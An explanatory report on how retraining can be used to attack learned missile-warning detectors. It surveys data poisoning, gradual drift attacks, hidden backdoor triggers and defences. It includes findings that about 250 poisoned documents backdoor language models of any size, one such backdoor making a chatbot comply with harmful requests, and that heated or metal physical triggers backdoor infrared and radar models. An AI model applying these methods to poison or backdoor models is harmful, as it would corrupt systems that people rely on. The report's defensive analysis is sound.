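# Retraining and Updates as a Route for Attacking Missile-Warning Detectors

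## How a learned warning detector works and why it must be updated

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and determining within minutes whether a country is under attack. The United States uses infrared satellites and ground radars to collect data, software to process it, and military officers to judge the result. A warning detector is the software that decides whether the data show a missile launch or attack. Engineers can write its rules by hand or use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from examples. A detector made with machine learning is called a learned detector.

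As missiles, sensors and backgrounds change, a detector trained on old data fits new data increasingly poorly, so its operators must retrain it and install the new version. Each update gives someone a chance to corrupt the detector without touching a satellite, radar or command link. Researchers have carried out such attacks on other kinds of learned model, but the danger to missile warning is inferred from that work and from what governments have disclosed about their systems.

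### The warning chain

Infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot plume from a missile's booster against the Earth's background, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The current constellation, the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), watches mainly from geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where each satellite stays over one part of the globe. Ground radars usually detect the missile later, once it has risen above their horizon, and measure its path from the radio pulses it reflects. Aircraft with their own sensors can fill gaps, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology.

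Signal processing turns the raw data into information an officer can use. Software marks detections, which are points that stand out from their surroundings, and links them over time into a track, which is the estimated path of one object, with its speed and heading. If a track meets a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, the system automatically generates an alert. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system does this only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The strict form of this rule, called dual phenomenology, requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, such as infrared and radar. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track.

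Alerts go to command centres such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials check them against other sources. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, because machines detect and track while human operators interpret. A plume could come from a test or a satellite launch rather than an attack, and Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

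According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023), planners allowed 30 minutes in total for the US option to launch land-based missiles while under attack. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, the operators' assessment, the call to the president and the decision.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

The best public example of a learned component in this chain is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, software that Northrop Grumman developed for SBIRS. It was developed because personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to a Space Force news release, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Those figures imply only about five real events a month.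 The software analyses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and sorts the track into real or false as the data arrive.

Public accounts stop short of the mathematics, but a standard classifier would work like this. For a track with features $x$, the model computes a score $s(x)$, often an estimate of the probability that the track is a real missile. The software reports the track if $s(x) \geq t$, where $t$ is the threshold. Two errors are possible:

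- A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not there. Its rate is the probability that $s(x) \geq t$ when there is no missile.
- A missed attack is a failure to report one that is. Its rate is the probability that $s(x) < t$ when there is a missile.

Raising $t$ gives fewer false alarms and more missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better model or better data can reduce both. The best $t$ depends on how bad each error is. If a miss does harm $C_M$, a false alarm does harm $C_F$, and the score is an accurate probability, then expected harm is lowest at $t = C_F/(C_F + C_M)$. Someone who thinks a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm should set $t$ at about 0.001 and report every track with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. The threshold is therefore a policy judgement stored as a single number, and editing that number changes the detector's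 behaviour without retraining.

Sodders reports that, in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the actual software could have cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page puts the cut at 70 per cent, and neither account explains the difference. Even with an 80 per cent cut, operators would see about 240 false tracks for each real one.

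The absence of misses is harder to interpret because Sodders doesn't break down the 100,000 tracks. If they had the same mix as the monthly traffic, only about 83 were real. A filter that passes all 83 could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A sample with more real launches would support a stronger claim.

The accounts also differ on what happens to a track that scores as false. Sodders writes of reducing the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would still show a doubtful track to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters for security because an operator can overrule the software's label only if the track appears on the screen.

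### What is in service and what is only planned

It is unclear whether this software entered service. Sodders gave early 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also reported a planned start in the SBIRS ground stations in 2025. In November 2026, Agahi still described the benefit as something that would follow "if successful".

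A newer ground system, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), is in service. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the system's second delivery, which brings new software for processing missile-warning data. The announcement from Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation, does not mention AI. Oxford (2025) reports in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* that the contractor, SciTec, credits the delivery with "dramatic performance enhancements". Hand-written software could improve performance as easily as a learned component, so it remains unclear whether machine learning helps FORGE decide what counts as a launch.

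Other public plans are further from use. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that would fuse radar, satellite and intelligence data into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds. The request covered both analyst-in-the-loop and automated workflows (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Senior officers see a key role for AI in the command-and-control system of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*). Golden Dome is meant to shoot missiles down, which is a separate task from telling a president whether a nuclear attack has begun.

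Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, has openly supported using AI. Saltini and colleagues note that its 2025 posture statement was the first with a section on AI in nuclear command and control. In it, General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, called AI "central" to modernising data collection, processing and decision support. Cotton also said that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that a later commander, Richard Correll, has repeated that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, and said that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, but say they had to rely on inference from open sources because much of the system is classified.

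Congress has put the human-control principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 allows AI in early warning but keeps human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode is a campaign group that helped develop the provision, so its summary is favourable. The summary does not cover how the software that decision-makers rely on is retrained, tested or approved.

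Public information about other nuclear states mostly covers how their systems are structured. According to Saltini and colleagues, Russia, like the United States, runs a vast system from the Cold War, while India and Pakistan have smaller and more centralised ones. China has a simpler system without much old hardware to work around, which makes it easier to bring in new technology, but this doesn't prove that it uses a learned detector. In congressional testimony, Gebara (2026) described a shift in China's posture towards launching on warning of an attack. If that is right, a false alarm in China's warning system would matter more than it once did.

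### Drift

Drift is change over time in the data a detector sees, which makes its training out of date. Stengel told C4ISRNET that when other countries modify their weapons or bring in new ones, "we then have to take those and add them to the training scenarios".

Hypersonic weapons are an obvious reason to update a detector. According to GAO, traditional missiles follow ballistic paths that are easy to predict, whereas hypersonic weapons fly at five times the speed of sound or more, spend most of their flight inside the atmosphere and can manoeuvre. A detector that has learned to associate real missiles with ballistic arcs could give a hypersonic weapon a low score. GAO also reports that current space-based systems have trouble detecting and tracking these weapons, so retraining alone may not be enough.

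The sensors are also changing. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which launched its first in 1970. More sensitive satellites will replace SBIRS, and the Space Development Agency is building a separate network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. GAO says that the agency plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and to replace each satellite after about five. A missile looks different from a few hundred miles up than from 22,000, so a detector that uses this data would have to work with a new generation of sensors every couple of years, indefinitely.

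Better sensors also produce more false tracks because they pick up more of everything. Stengel makes this point, as does an interviewee in a sponsored Breaking Defense article (2024), who says the new systems produce more detections, tracks and false alarms than the old ones. Some of that clutter comes from the ground. The retired satellites could detect forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to Albon, and both vary from year to year.

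All this creates pressure to update faster. The Defense Innovation Unit says it is hard to "keep threat models current" with existing tools. Space Operations Command says FORGE's modular design allows continuous delivery of new capabilities, and DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the Space Force moved to a new delivery model to have critical parts of FORGE ready on time. There are good reasons to update faster, but a team that does so has more updates to protect and less time to examine each one.

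### Training for an attack that has never happened

No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another, so a learned detector has to generalise from events that resemble an attack: test launches, space launches and the shorter-range missiles of regional wars. The Defense Support Program detected launches in Iraq in 1991, for instance, and Northrop Grumman trained its software on archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false. Even these examples of missiles are scarce. Sodders's figures imply about 5.4 real events a month, or about 65 a year, compared with nearly 78,000 examples a year of something else.

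Falcone and colleagues expect developers to fill the gap with simulated launches. They warn that these simulations are only as good as the intelligence about foreign missiles behind them, and that there may be too few real events to check the results against. In their example, a detector trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles misclassifies a new North Korean one. They argue from principle and report no experiment, but the argument fits how classifiers generally behave.

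This imbalance also makes a detector look better than it is. In Sodders's figures, a detector that always answered "no missile" would classify 99.9 per cent of the tracks correctly but miss every missile. Falcone and colleagues worry that operators who see a system correctly report "no attack" day after day may come to think it is more accurate than it is, an effect psychologists call automation bias.

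A shortage of real examples helps an attacker because each example, and each assumption in the simulator, then has more influence on training.

### The update pipeline

The update pipeline is the series of steps from collecting new data to running a changed model. The steps below are typical of machine-learning software and do not describe any particular warning system.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what can alter the model here |
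|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors, archives and simulators supply new tracks | Sensor makers, firmware and calibration; authors of simulations; foreign states, whose launches become training data |
| Labelling | Analysts or software mark each track as real or false | Analysts, labelling tools and the intelligence reports behind them |
| Training | A program fits the model to the labelled tracks | Engineers, training code, outside software libraries, any existing model used as a starting point |
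| Testing | Testers compare the new model with the old one and set the threshold | Whoever chooses the test data, the pass mark and the threshold |
| Packaging | Tools convert the model into the form that the operational computers run | Conversion tools, compilers, and anyone with write access to the stored files |
| Approval | Officials review the evidence and authorise release | The approvers, and whoever prepares their evidence |
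| Installation | Staff or delivery software load the new version and switch it on | System administrators, maintenance contractors, the delivery software itself |

Packaging produces model artifacts, the files that make up the delivered model. These files contain the weights (the numbers learned in training), the configuration, the code that prepares incoming data, and sometimes a compiled version of the model.

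Retraining is harder to review than an ordinary software update. A reviewer can read a line of code that a programmer has changed, but retraining may change nearly every weight in a model, and no one can tell by reading the new weights what the detector will now do. Poisoning, the corruption of training data, can therefore pass through every later stage without leaving anything for a code reviewer to find. Tampering with the model after the tests avoids them altogether, but it leaves clearer evidence because the installed file no longer matches the tested one.

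### What an attacker may want

Falcone and colleagues distinguish two goals of spoofing, or feeding false data into a warning system: hiding real missiles and inventing false ones. They were not writing about retraining, but the same goals apply to attacks made through it.

An attacker might try to cause a false alarm by making the detector report an attack that is not happening. Falcone and colleagues think this is most likely to appeal to terrorists or a weaker state hoping to set two nuclear powers against each other. The attacker would have to satisfy the two-sensor rule and then convince the officers that the attack was real. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false.

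Falcone and colleagues expect that a nuclear peer would be the one to try to make the detector miss an attack, since a first strike would be more effective if Washington had less time to decide. Delaying detection would be enough, because losing even five of the 25 minutes available is serious.

Of an attacker's possible aims, undermining trust in warning requires the least technical success. Falcone and colleagues argue that cyber attacks can reduce confidence in early warning and make a genuine attack hard to tell from a false alarm, and that a compromised supply chain could undermine leaders' confidence that they can retaliate at all. Even if the corrupted model does not work, proof that someone has tampered with an update may be enough, and perhaps a credible rumour would be too. Operators then have to choose between a detector they doubt and an older version that drift has made worse.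 Discovering the tampering does not defeat this kind of attack, so a control that reveals tampering but cannot show which versions are clean would leave much of the damage in place.

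## Retraining data that gradually shift a detector

When a detector learns from operational data, what its sensors observe this year affects what it reports next year. Someone who can influence those observations can therefore influence the model without access to the archive, the training code or the staff. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of poisoning on network monitors and web servers.

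### Adding data and altering data

Kloft and Laskov (2010) borrow two terms from file permissions in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. An attacker with "write" permission can change the stored training data, while one with only "append" permission can add to them by doing something that the system will record. Append permission gives less control but is much easier to get. Anyone who can send a request to a website has append permission for the software that monitors the site, and any state that launches missiles has it for the satellites that watch for them.

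Signed data records can expose an altered record because it no longer matches the original. They don't flag an appended record, which is genuine in that the sensor worked, the event happened and the analyst labelled it correctly. The archive can therefore be accurate in every entry and still skew the detector's training, because the attacker chose some of what went into it.

A detector that learns what is normal accepts observations up to some boundary. The attacker produces observations just inside that boundary, retraining shifts it towards them, and the next observations can go slightly further. Eventually the detector accepts an event that would once have raised an alarm.

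### The ANTIDOTE experiment

The classic demonstration is *ANTIDOTE* (2009), in which Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. They used traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. The detector relied on principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. Four directions captured most of the variation in normal traffic, and the detector raised an alarm when too much of a five-minute measurement lay outside them. Each week it retrained on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged.

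PCA models the directions in which traffic varies most, so the attacker sent extra traffic to make the volume on one route vary more. After retraining, the detector treated large swings on that route as normal and was more likely to miss a flood there. The researchers measured the effect by simulating a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute slot of a test week.

When trained on clean data, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of the floods. After one week of poisoning that raised average traffic on the route by 10 per cent, it missed 28 per cent, even though the attacker could see traffic only at one entry point. An attacker who knew all present and future traffic, which the group considered unrealistic, raised the miss rate to 38 per cent with the same increase in traffic. With 20 per cent extra traffic, the detector did little better than guessing at any threshold, so resetting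 the threshold would not have fixed the problem.

An operator might notice a sudden jump in traffic, so the group tested a slower version, which they called Boiling Frog, in which traffic on the route grew by a fixed percentage each week. Growth of 5 per cent a week raised the rate of missed attacks to 50 per cent in three weeks, and growth of 15 per cent raised it above 70 per cent. The weekly filter removed only about 5 per cent of the added traffic at growth rates of 5 per cent or less. At 15 per cent it removed more at first, but within about a month the poisoned detector was letting nearly all the added traffic through.

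The group tested the slow attack on simulated traffic because the real Abilene data changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. They argued that stable data should favour the defender, which makes the result stronger. The variability of the real data also suggests that ordinary drift could make this detector unreliable without any attacker.

Detectors that monitor physical processes may be harder to shift. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied neural networks that keep learning from industrial control systems and found considerable resistance to poisoning. Missile plumes also obey physics, which limits what an attacker can arrange, but no published experiment measures by how much.

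### How far an average can move

Rubinstein and colleagues measured how far one detector moved. Kloft and Laskov worked out how far a simpler one can move at all. Their detector computes the average of its training data and raises an alarm when a new observation lies more than a fixed distance, the radius, from that average. They proved that the attacker does best by placing every observation exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the event to be hidden. The result then depends on how much data the detector keeps and how much of it the attacker supplies:

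- If the detector starts with $n$ observations, keeps everything and receives only the attacker's data from then on, $i$ new observations move the average by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii. Moving it three radii takes about 19 times the original data.
- If the detector keeps only a fixed number $n$ of observations, so that it can follow drift, the average moves $i/n$ radii. Three radii now take only $3n$ observations, and the movement has no limit.
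- If the attacker supplies a fraction $\nu$ of the new data and honest sources supply the rest, the expected movement never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts.

A one-dimensional example shows where the last limit comes from. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a signal exceeds the learned mean plus $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the normal spread of the signal. Honest data average 0, $\sigma$ stays fixed, and the operators retrain on a fresh window of data each time. In every window, a share $f$ of the observations sits exactly at the current threshold. If the mean after $k$ rounds is $m_k$, the next one is

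$$m_{k+1} = (1-f)\cdot 0 + f(m_k + 3\sigma).$$

The mean stops moving when $m = f(m + 3\sigma)$, which gives

$$m = \frac{3\sigma f}{1-f}.$$

This is Kloft and Laskov's limit with a radius of $3\sigma$.

| Attacker's share $f$ | Mean after one retraining | Mean after three | Final mean | Final threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15σ | 0.16σ | 0.16σ | 3.16σ |
| 0.2 | 0.60σ | 0.74σ | 0.75σ | 3.75σ |
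| 0.5 | 1.50σ | 2.63σ | 3σ | 6σ |

The shift is bounded because honest data pull the mean back towards 0 more strongly the further it has moved, while the attacker's push stays the same. The push is constant because poisoned observations can never be more than $3\sigma$ above the current mean. At $f = 0.2$, the two balance when the mean reaches $0.75\sigma$. Most of the shift happens in the first few rounds, so the attacker gains little from continuing longer. To hide an event of size $5\sigma$, the attacker needs a share of at least 0.4.

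Kloft and Laskov tested their limit on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2 per cent, the simulated attack succeeded at 16 per cent and failed at 14 per cent.

### What removes the limit

This result depends heavily on the assumption that $\sigma$ stays fixed. Engineers would normally re-estimate the spread along with the mean, and observations at the threshold increase both. If legitimate data have spread $\sigma$, the threshold then settles at $3\sigma/\sqrt{1-10f}$. With a 5 per cent share, that is $4.24\sigma$, compared with $3.16\sigma$ when the spread is fixed. At 10 per cent the expression has no finite value, and the threshold rises for as long as the attack continues.

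Losing honest data also weakens the limit. A detector with both upper and lower thresholds starts to reject honest observations once its mean has moved far enough. If the software leaves those observations out of the next window, the attacker's share of that window grows and the shift can accelerate. If no honest data remain, the mean moves by a full $3\sigma$ at every retraining.

The example also assumes that nothing above the threshold enters the training data. If analysts examine an alarm, correctly decide that it was harmless and add it to the normal examples, that single observation can move the mean by any amount if it is extreme enough.

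The attacker's share of the training data matters most where recorded events are few. At the rates Sodders reported for the Space Force's infrared satellites, an attacker would have to cause nearly 4,000 false tracks to supply 5 per cent of a year's total, but would need only three or four launches to supply 5 per cent of the roughly 65 real events. A state that accounted for 13 of the 65 would supply a fifth of that year's missile examples just by testing its own missiles. If only one state flies a new type of missile, it supplies every example of that type.

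These figures illustrate exposure but don't predict how a real warning detector would respond. The Space Force's false-track software, for example, does not compare a single signal with a running average. A longer archive would also reduce any one year's share of the data, since 13 launches would make up only 2 per cent of ten years' worth of events. But old launches may be a poor guide to current missiles.

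### Models that learn one batch at a time

In the examples so far, each new model learns from a window of data all at once. In continual learning, engineers instead train the existing model further on each new batch, often without going back to earlier data. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested what one bad batch does to such a model. Their attacker, like a dishonest data supplier, can degrade the images in one batch, for instance by blurring them, but leaves the labels correct and knows nothing about the model or the other batches.

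In one test they divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, into five batches of two categories each. They then corrupted every training picture in one category of the third batch. With one common training method, final accuracy fell from 62.3 to 43.8 per cent on the earlier batches and from 63.9 to 50.2 per cent on the later batches, which were clean. When they trained a model on all ten categories together, the same corruption did not harm the categories outside that batch. A second continual-learning method lost accuracy on the earlier batches but not on the later ones.

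The attack required heavy corruption. In a similar test on 100 categories, corrupting 80 per cent of the pictures in the affected categories did far less damage than corrupting all of them. Such heavy corruption would be hard to arrange in a large mixed archive but easier in a small batch from one supplier. Mixing examples from earlier batches into later training also weakened the attack. Stengel's remark about adding new weapons to the training scenarios suggests that Northrop Grumman keeps the old ones, but it is unclear from public accounts whether each new version is trained from scratch.

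Pawlak and colleagues also identified a problem with testing an updated model on data held out from each new batch, as engineers often do. If the batch is corrupt, the held-out data are too, so the model scores reasonably well on them while doing much worse on clean data. An independent set of test events avoids this.

### Why poisoning can look like drift

Retraining is meant to make the detector follow changes in the data, so it can also make the detector follow changes made by an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues noted earlier that a learning program cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) proved a version of this for a large family of continual-learning methods that limit how far each update can move from the previous model.

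They classify attacks by how many batches the attacker poisons, how strongly, and whether the poison shifts the average of the data or only adds noise around it. If the attacker shifts the data in a fixed proportion of all batches, then in some cases no method in the family can guarantee that the model's error eventually disappears, even if each shift is limited in size. A method strict enough to reject the attacker's shifts would also reject genuine changes. Boiling Frog belongs to this class because it shifts the data a little in every round.

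Hu and Duan found two kinds of attack that a defender can handle. One is noise of limited strength that averages out to zero, even if it affects every batch. The other is a fixed number of attacks in an ever longer sequence of batches, even if each attack is very strong. Against the second kind, they compare the two most recent updates and discard both if the difference is abnormally large. In tests with 10 poisoned batches out of 100, this caught every attack, even though the attacks had not visibly lowered accuracy on one of the two image collections. Their proofs assume a linear model and an attacker who corrupts only the values the model learns to predict. The bound on the remaining error grows with the square of the number of poisoned batches, so ten poisoned batches can add a hundred times as much to the bound as one.

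Missile warning may contain an even harder case. When a state tests a new missile, the operators of a warning detector have good reason to train on the recording. The recording is valuable if the state would use that missile in a war, but it is poison if the state flew the missile that way mainly to mislead the detector. No statistical test on the recording can reveal the state's intentions, so operators need other evidence, such as intelligence about the missile programme. They can also check how widely a change appears. A new kind of clutter that every satellite records over several continents is probably natural, while a change confined to one state's launches deserves more suspicion, although a new missile would produce that pattern too.

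### Screening the data

Limiting the share of training data that any one source can supply acts directly on $f$. To set the limit, engineers need to know how much poisoned data their detector can tolerate. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates this for three common detection methods by calculating the minimum number of poisoned samples an attacker would need. In missile warning, however, the states with most reason to poison the data are also the ones whose missiles the detector most needs to recognise. Engineers could keep every launch but reduce the combined weight of one state's launches in training, which would limit the damage but slow the detector's learning about that state's new weapons.

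Robust statistics, which are less sensitive to extreme values, reduce the effect of any poisoned data that gets in. If the detector in the worked example used the median instead of the mean, and the clean data followed a bell curve, a 5 per cent share of poisoned data would move the centre by $0.07\sigma$ instead of $0.16\sigma$. A 20 per cent share would move it by $0.32\sigma$ instead of $0.75\sigma$. At 50 per cent the median does worse than the mean, because it jumps to the attacker's observations at every retraining and never settles, while the mean stops at $3\sigma$.

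Rubinstein and colleagues based their defence, ANTIDOTE, on the same idea. It replaces variance in PCA with a measure based on medians and sets the alarm threshold by a method that tolerates outliers. They report that poisoning had little effect on it and that it performed about as well as the original detector on clean data. The group's earlier paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), had found that giving PCA more components did not help. Robust methods pose a difficulty for a warning detector because they resist rare examples, including the first few flights of a new missile.

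Delay gives operators time to look for side effects. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the false-alarm rate before using them. If the rate passes a set limit, the operators restore a safe version and suspend updates. In their web experiment the normal rate was 0.1 per cent and a limit of 0.5 per cent was practical. With that limit, an attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data can move the average by no more than 0.058 radii, which is too little to start the faster shift that comes from losing honest data. The check suits a warning detector less well, because its false alarms are already so numerous and variable that a small rise would be hard to attribute. Poisoning in the one-sided worked example also causes no extra false alarms. A longer delay could still help if it gives intelligence analysts time to explain an unusual launch.

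If operators compare each new model only with the previous one, a patient attacker's changes can more easily go unnoticed. Growth of 5 per cent a week is modest, but it compounds to 63 per cent in ten weeks. Comparing new models with a fixed older one, trained on data that the operators trust, reveals the accumulated change. It doesn't identify the cause, because drift also accumulates without an attack. Training another version without one source's data helps narrow down the cause by showing how much that source changed the result.

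Automatic comparison also makes mistakes. Pawlak and colleagues tested a check that measures how much each new batch changes the model's internal responses and restores the previous version if the change is too large. It caught 80 per cent of the simpler attacks and 60 per cent of the subtler ones, with overall accuracies of 92.3 and 86.2 per cent. But 92 per cent of the batches were clean, so a check that never raised an alarm would have been 92 per cent accurate. The published figures imply that the check wrongly rejected roughly 7 to 12 per cent of clean batches. For a warning detector, each such rejection would delay an update it may need.

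Gradual poisoning does not need wrong labels, which human reviewers can correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) modelled a malware filter in which a second program picks the 500 least familiar files for analysts to examine. The program chose from about 6,200 new files in one collection and about 4,100 in the other. The attacker's malware had to pass the filter and stay out of the 500.

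This second hurdle sometimes helped, because adding more poison could make the attacker's files look less familiar and lower the attack's success rate. But the attacker could still add files to the training data. Yang and colleagues assume that reviewers label every added file correctly but have too many files to notice small changes. Under that assumption, harmless files with a hidden pattern that can be used to create a backdoor enter the training set correctly labeled as harmless.

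Missile analysts would have an advantage with real launches because there are few enough to study one by one. They could ask why a state flew a missile in a particular way, and hold the recording back from training if the answer is unclear. But an analyst whose only task is to label the track will correctly write "missile", and the recording will go into the next training set.

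## Hidden triggers and whether testing can find them

Gradual poisoning changes how a detector treats ordinary data, so comparing it with an older version can reveal the change. A backdoor is harder to notice because the detector behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, so testers who don't know the trigger will measure its usual rates of false alarms and missed attacks.

### How a backdoor leaves normal accuracy intact

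To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and pairs them with the answer that the trigger should later produce. If these examples make up a share $q$ of the training set, training minimises a combined error,

$$L = (1-q)\,L_{\text{clean}} + q\,L_{\text{trigger}},$$

where the two terms are the average errors on clean and on triggered examples. The terms hardly compete, because clean examples do not contain the trigger. A neural network usually has room to learn the real task and one extra rule. The extra rule is also easy to learn: in the training data the trigger predicts its label perfectly, while genuine features such as speed or brightness predict theirs only roughly.

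Researchers measure a backdoor's success by the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer. Both are high when a backdoor succeeds. In a warning detector, a trigger linked to "no missile" would make the detector miss an attack, and a trigger linked to "missile" would cause a false alarm.

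The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) credits the idea of backdoors to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who published *BadNets*, a paper on weaknesses in the supply chain for machine-learning models, in 2017. The survey also describes later versions, including backdoors in models that classify satellite images. In one autonomous-driving test, a sticker on a stop sign made the corrupted model read the sign as a speed limit of 100 km/h.

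The poisoned examples can carry correct labels, as in the malware filter that Yang and colleagues modelled. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the same technique in models that separate harmless network traffic from the traffic of hijacked computers. The testers added a trigger only to harmless traffic, and hostile traffic with the trigger was then more likely to pass as harmless.

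### How many poisoned examples it takes

Until recently, researchers usually described poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that a large enough archive would dilute it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that.

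The group mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase just before gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The group measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, so more than 20 times as much clean text made no real difference.

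Smaller experiments with other backdoors gave the same pattern. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and another made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

Showing that 99.9 per cent of a warning detector's data archive is clean does not rule out a backdoor. Operators also cannot count on the next clean update to remove one, especially if they make each version by further training the previous one.

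The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to missile-warning detectors. Souly and colleagues measured it on text models far larger than a typical sensor classifier, and larger models can learn from fewer examples, so a small classifier might need more. How easily 250 examples would be noticed also depends on the kind of track. At the rates Sodders reported for the Space Force, 250 false tracks would be 0.3 per cent of a year's total, which few people would notice in an archive, while 250 real launches would be nearly four years' worth.

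### Experiments on infrared and radar

Published work on infrared detectors is the closest match to the first stage of missile warning. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) attacked models that find cars and people in thermal-camera images. In the digital version, they pasted a block of pixels onto cars in a public collection of 13,460 images and changed the label to "person". The attack succeeded about half the time when 1 per cent of the images were poisoned, and 85 per cent of the time at 2 per cent, which is at most about 270 images.

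For the physical version, the researchers built a heated signboard for less than five dollars, filmed it beside cars in a car park and trained a model on the frames. The sign's temperature acted as a switch. The attack worked on 96 to 98 per cent of cars when the sign was in the temperature range the researchers had chosen, and on 6 to 9 per cent when it was in the other range. A tester could therefore have the right object in view at the wrong temperature and see nothing wrong.

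*Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a radar-based model that recognised six hand gestures at distances of 0.8 to 2 metres. The trigger was a small aluminium plate on the person's body. With the plate in its best position, the model classified 84 per cent of "push" gestures as "pull". Hiding the plate under clothing made almost no difference.

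| Experiment | Trigger | Poisoned share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal images of roads (Yin and colleagues) | Digital: block of pixels | 1% | 52.8% |
| Same | Digital | 2% | 85.3% |
| Same | Digital | 10% | 97.3% |
| Thermal video of a car park (Yin and colleagues) | Physical: heated sign | 20%, a quarter of it with correct labels | 95.7–98.4% |
| Radar recordings of gestures (Bi and colleagues) | Physical: aluminium plate | 40% | 84% |

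Both physical attacks used a lot of poisoned training data, and Bi and colleagues don't say what their 40 per cent is a share of. The car-park frames came from videos of the same route, so the test images probably looked much like the training images. These results show that heat and reflected radio waves can carry a trigger, but they give little evidence of how easily an attacker could do it at long range.

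Accuracy on clean data did not consistently reveal the backdoors. The radar model scored about 95 per cent on clean "push" and "pull" tests, compared with 99.4 per cent for the original model in the hallway where Bi and colleagues had trained it. In the digital infrared test, poisoning 2 per cent of the training data lowered clean accuracy by about one point. In the car park, the backdoored models scored 4 to 6 points higher than the clean one at finding cars in clean images, so an official choosing on test scores would have approved a backdoored model. The poisoned frames had presumably given those models more to learn from.

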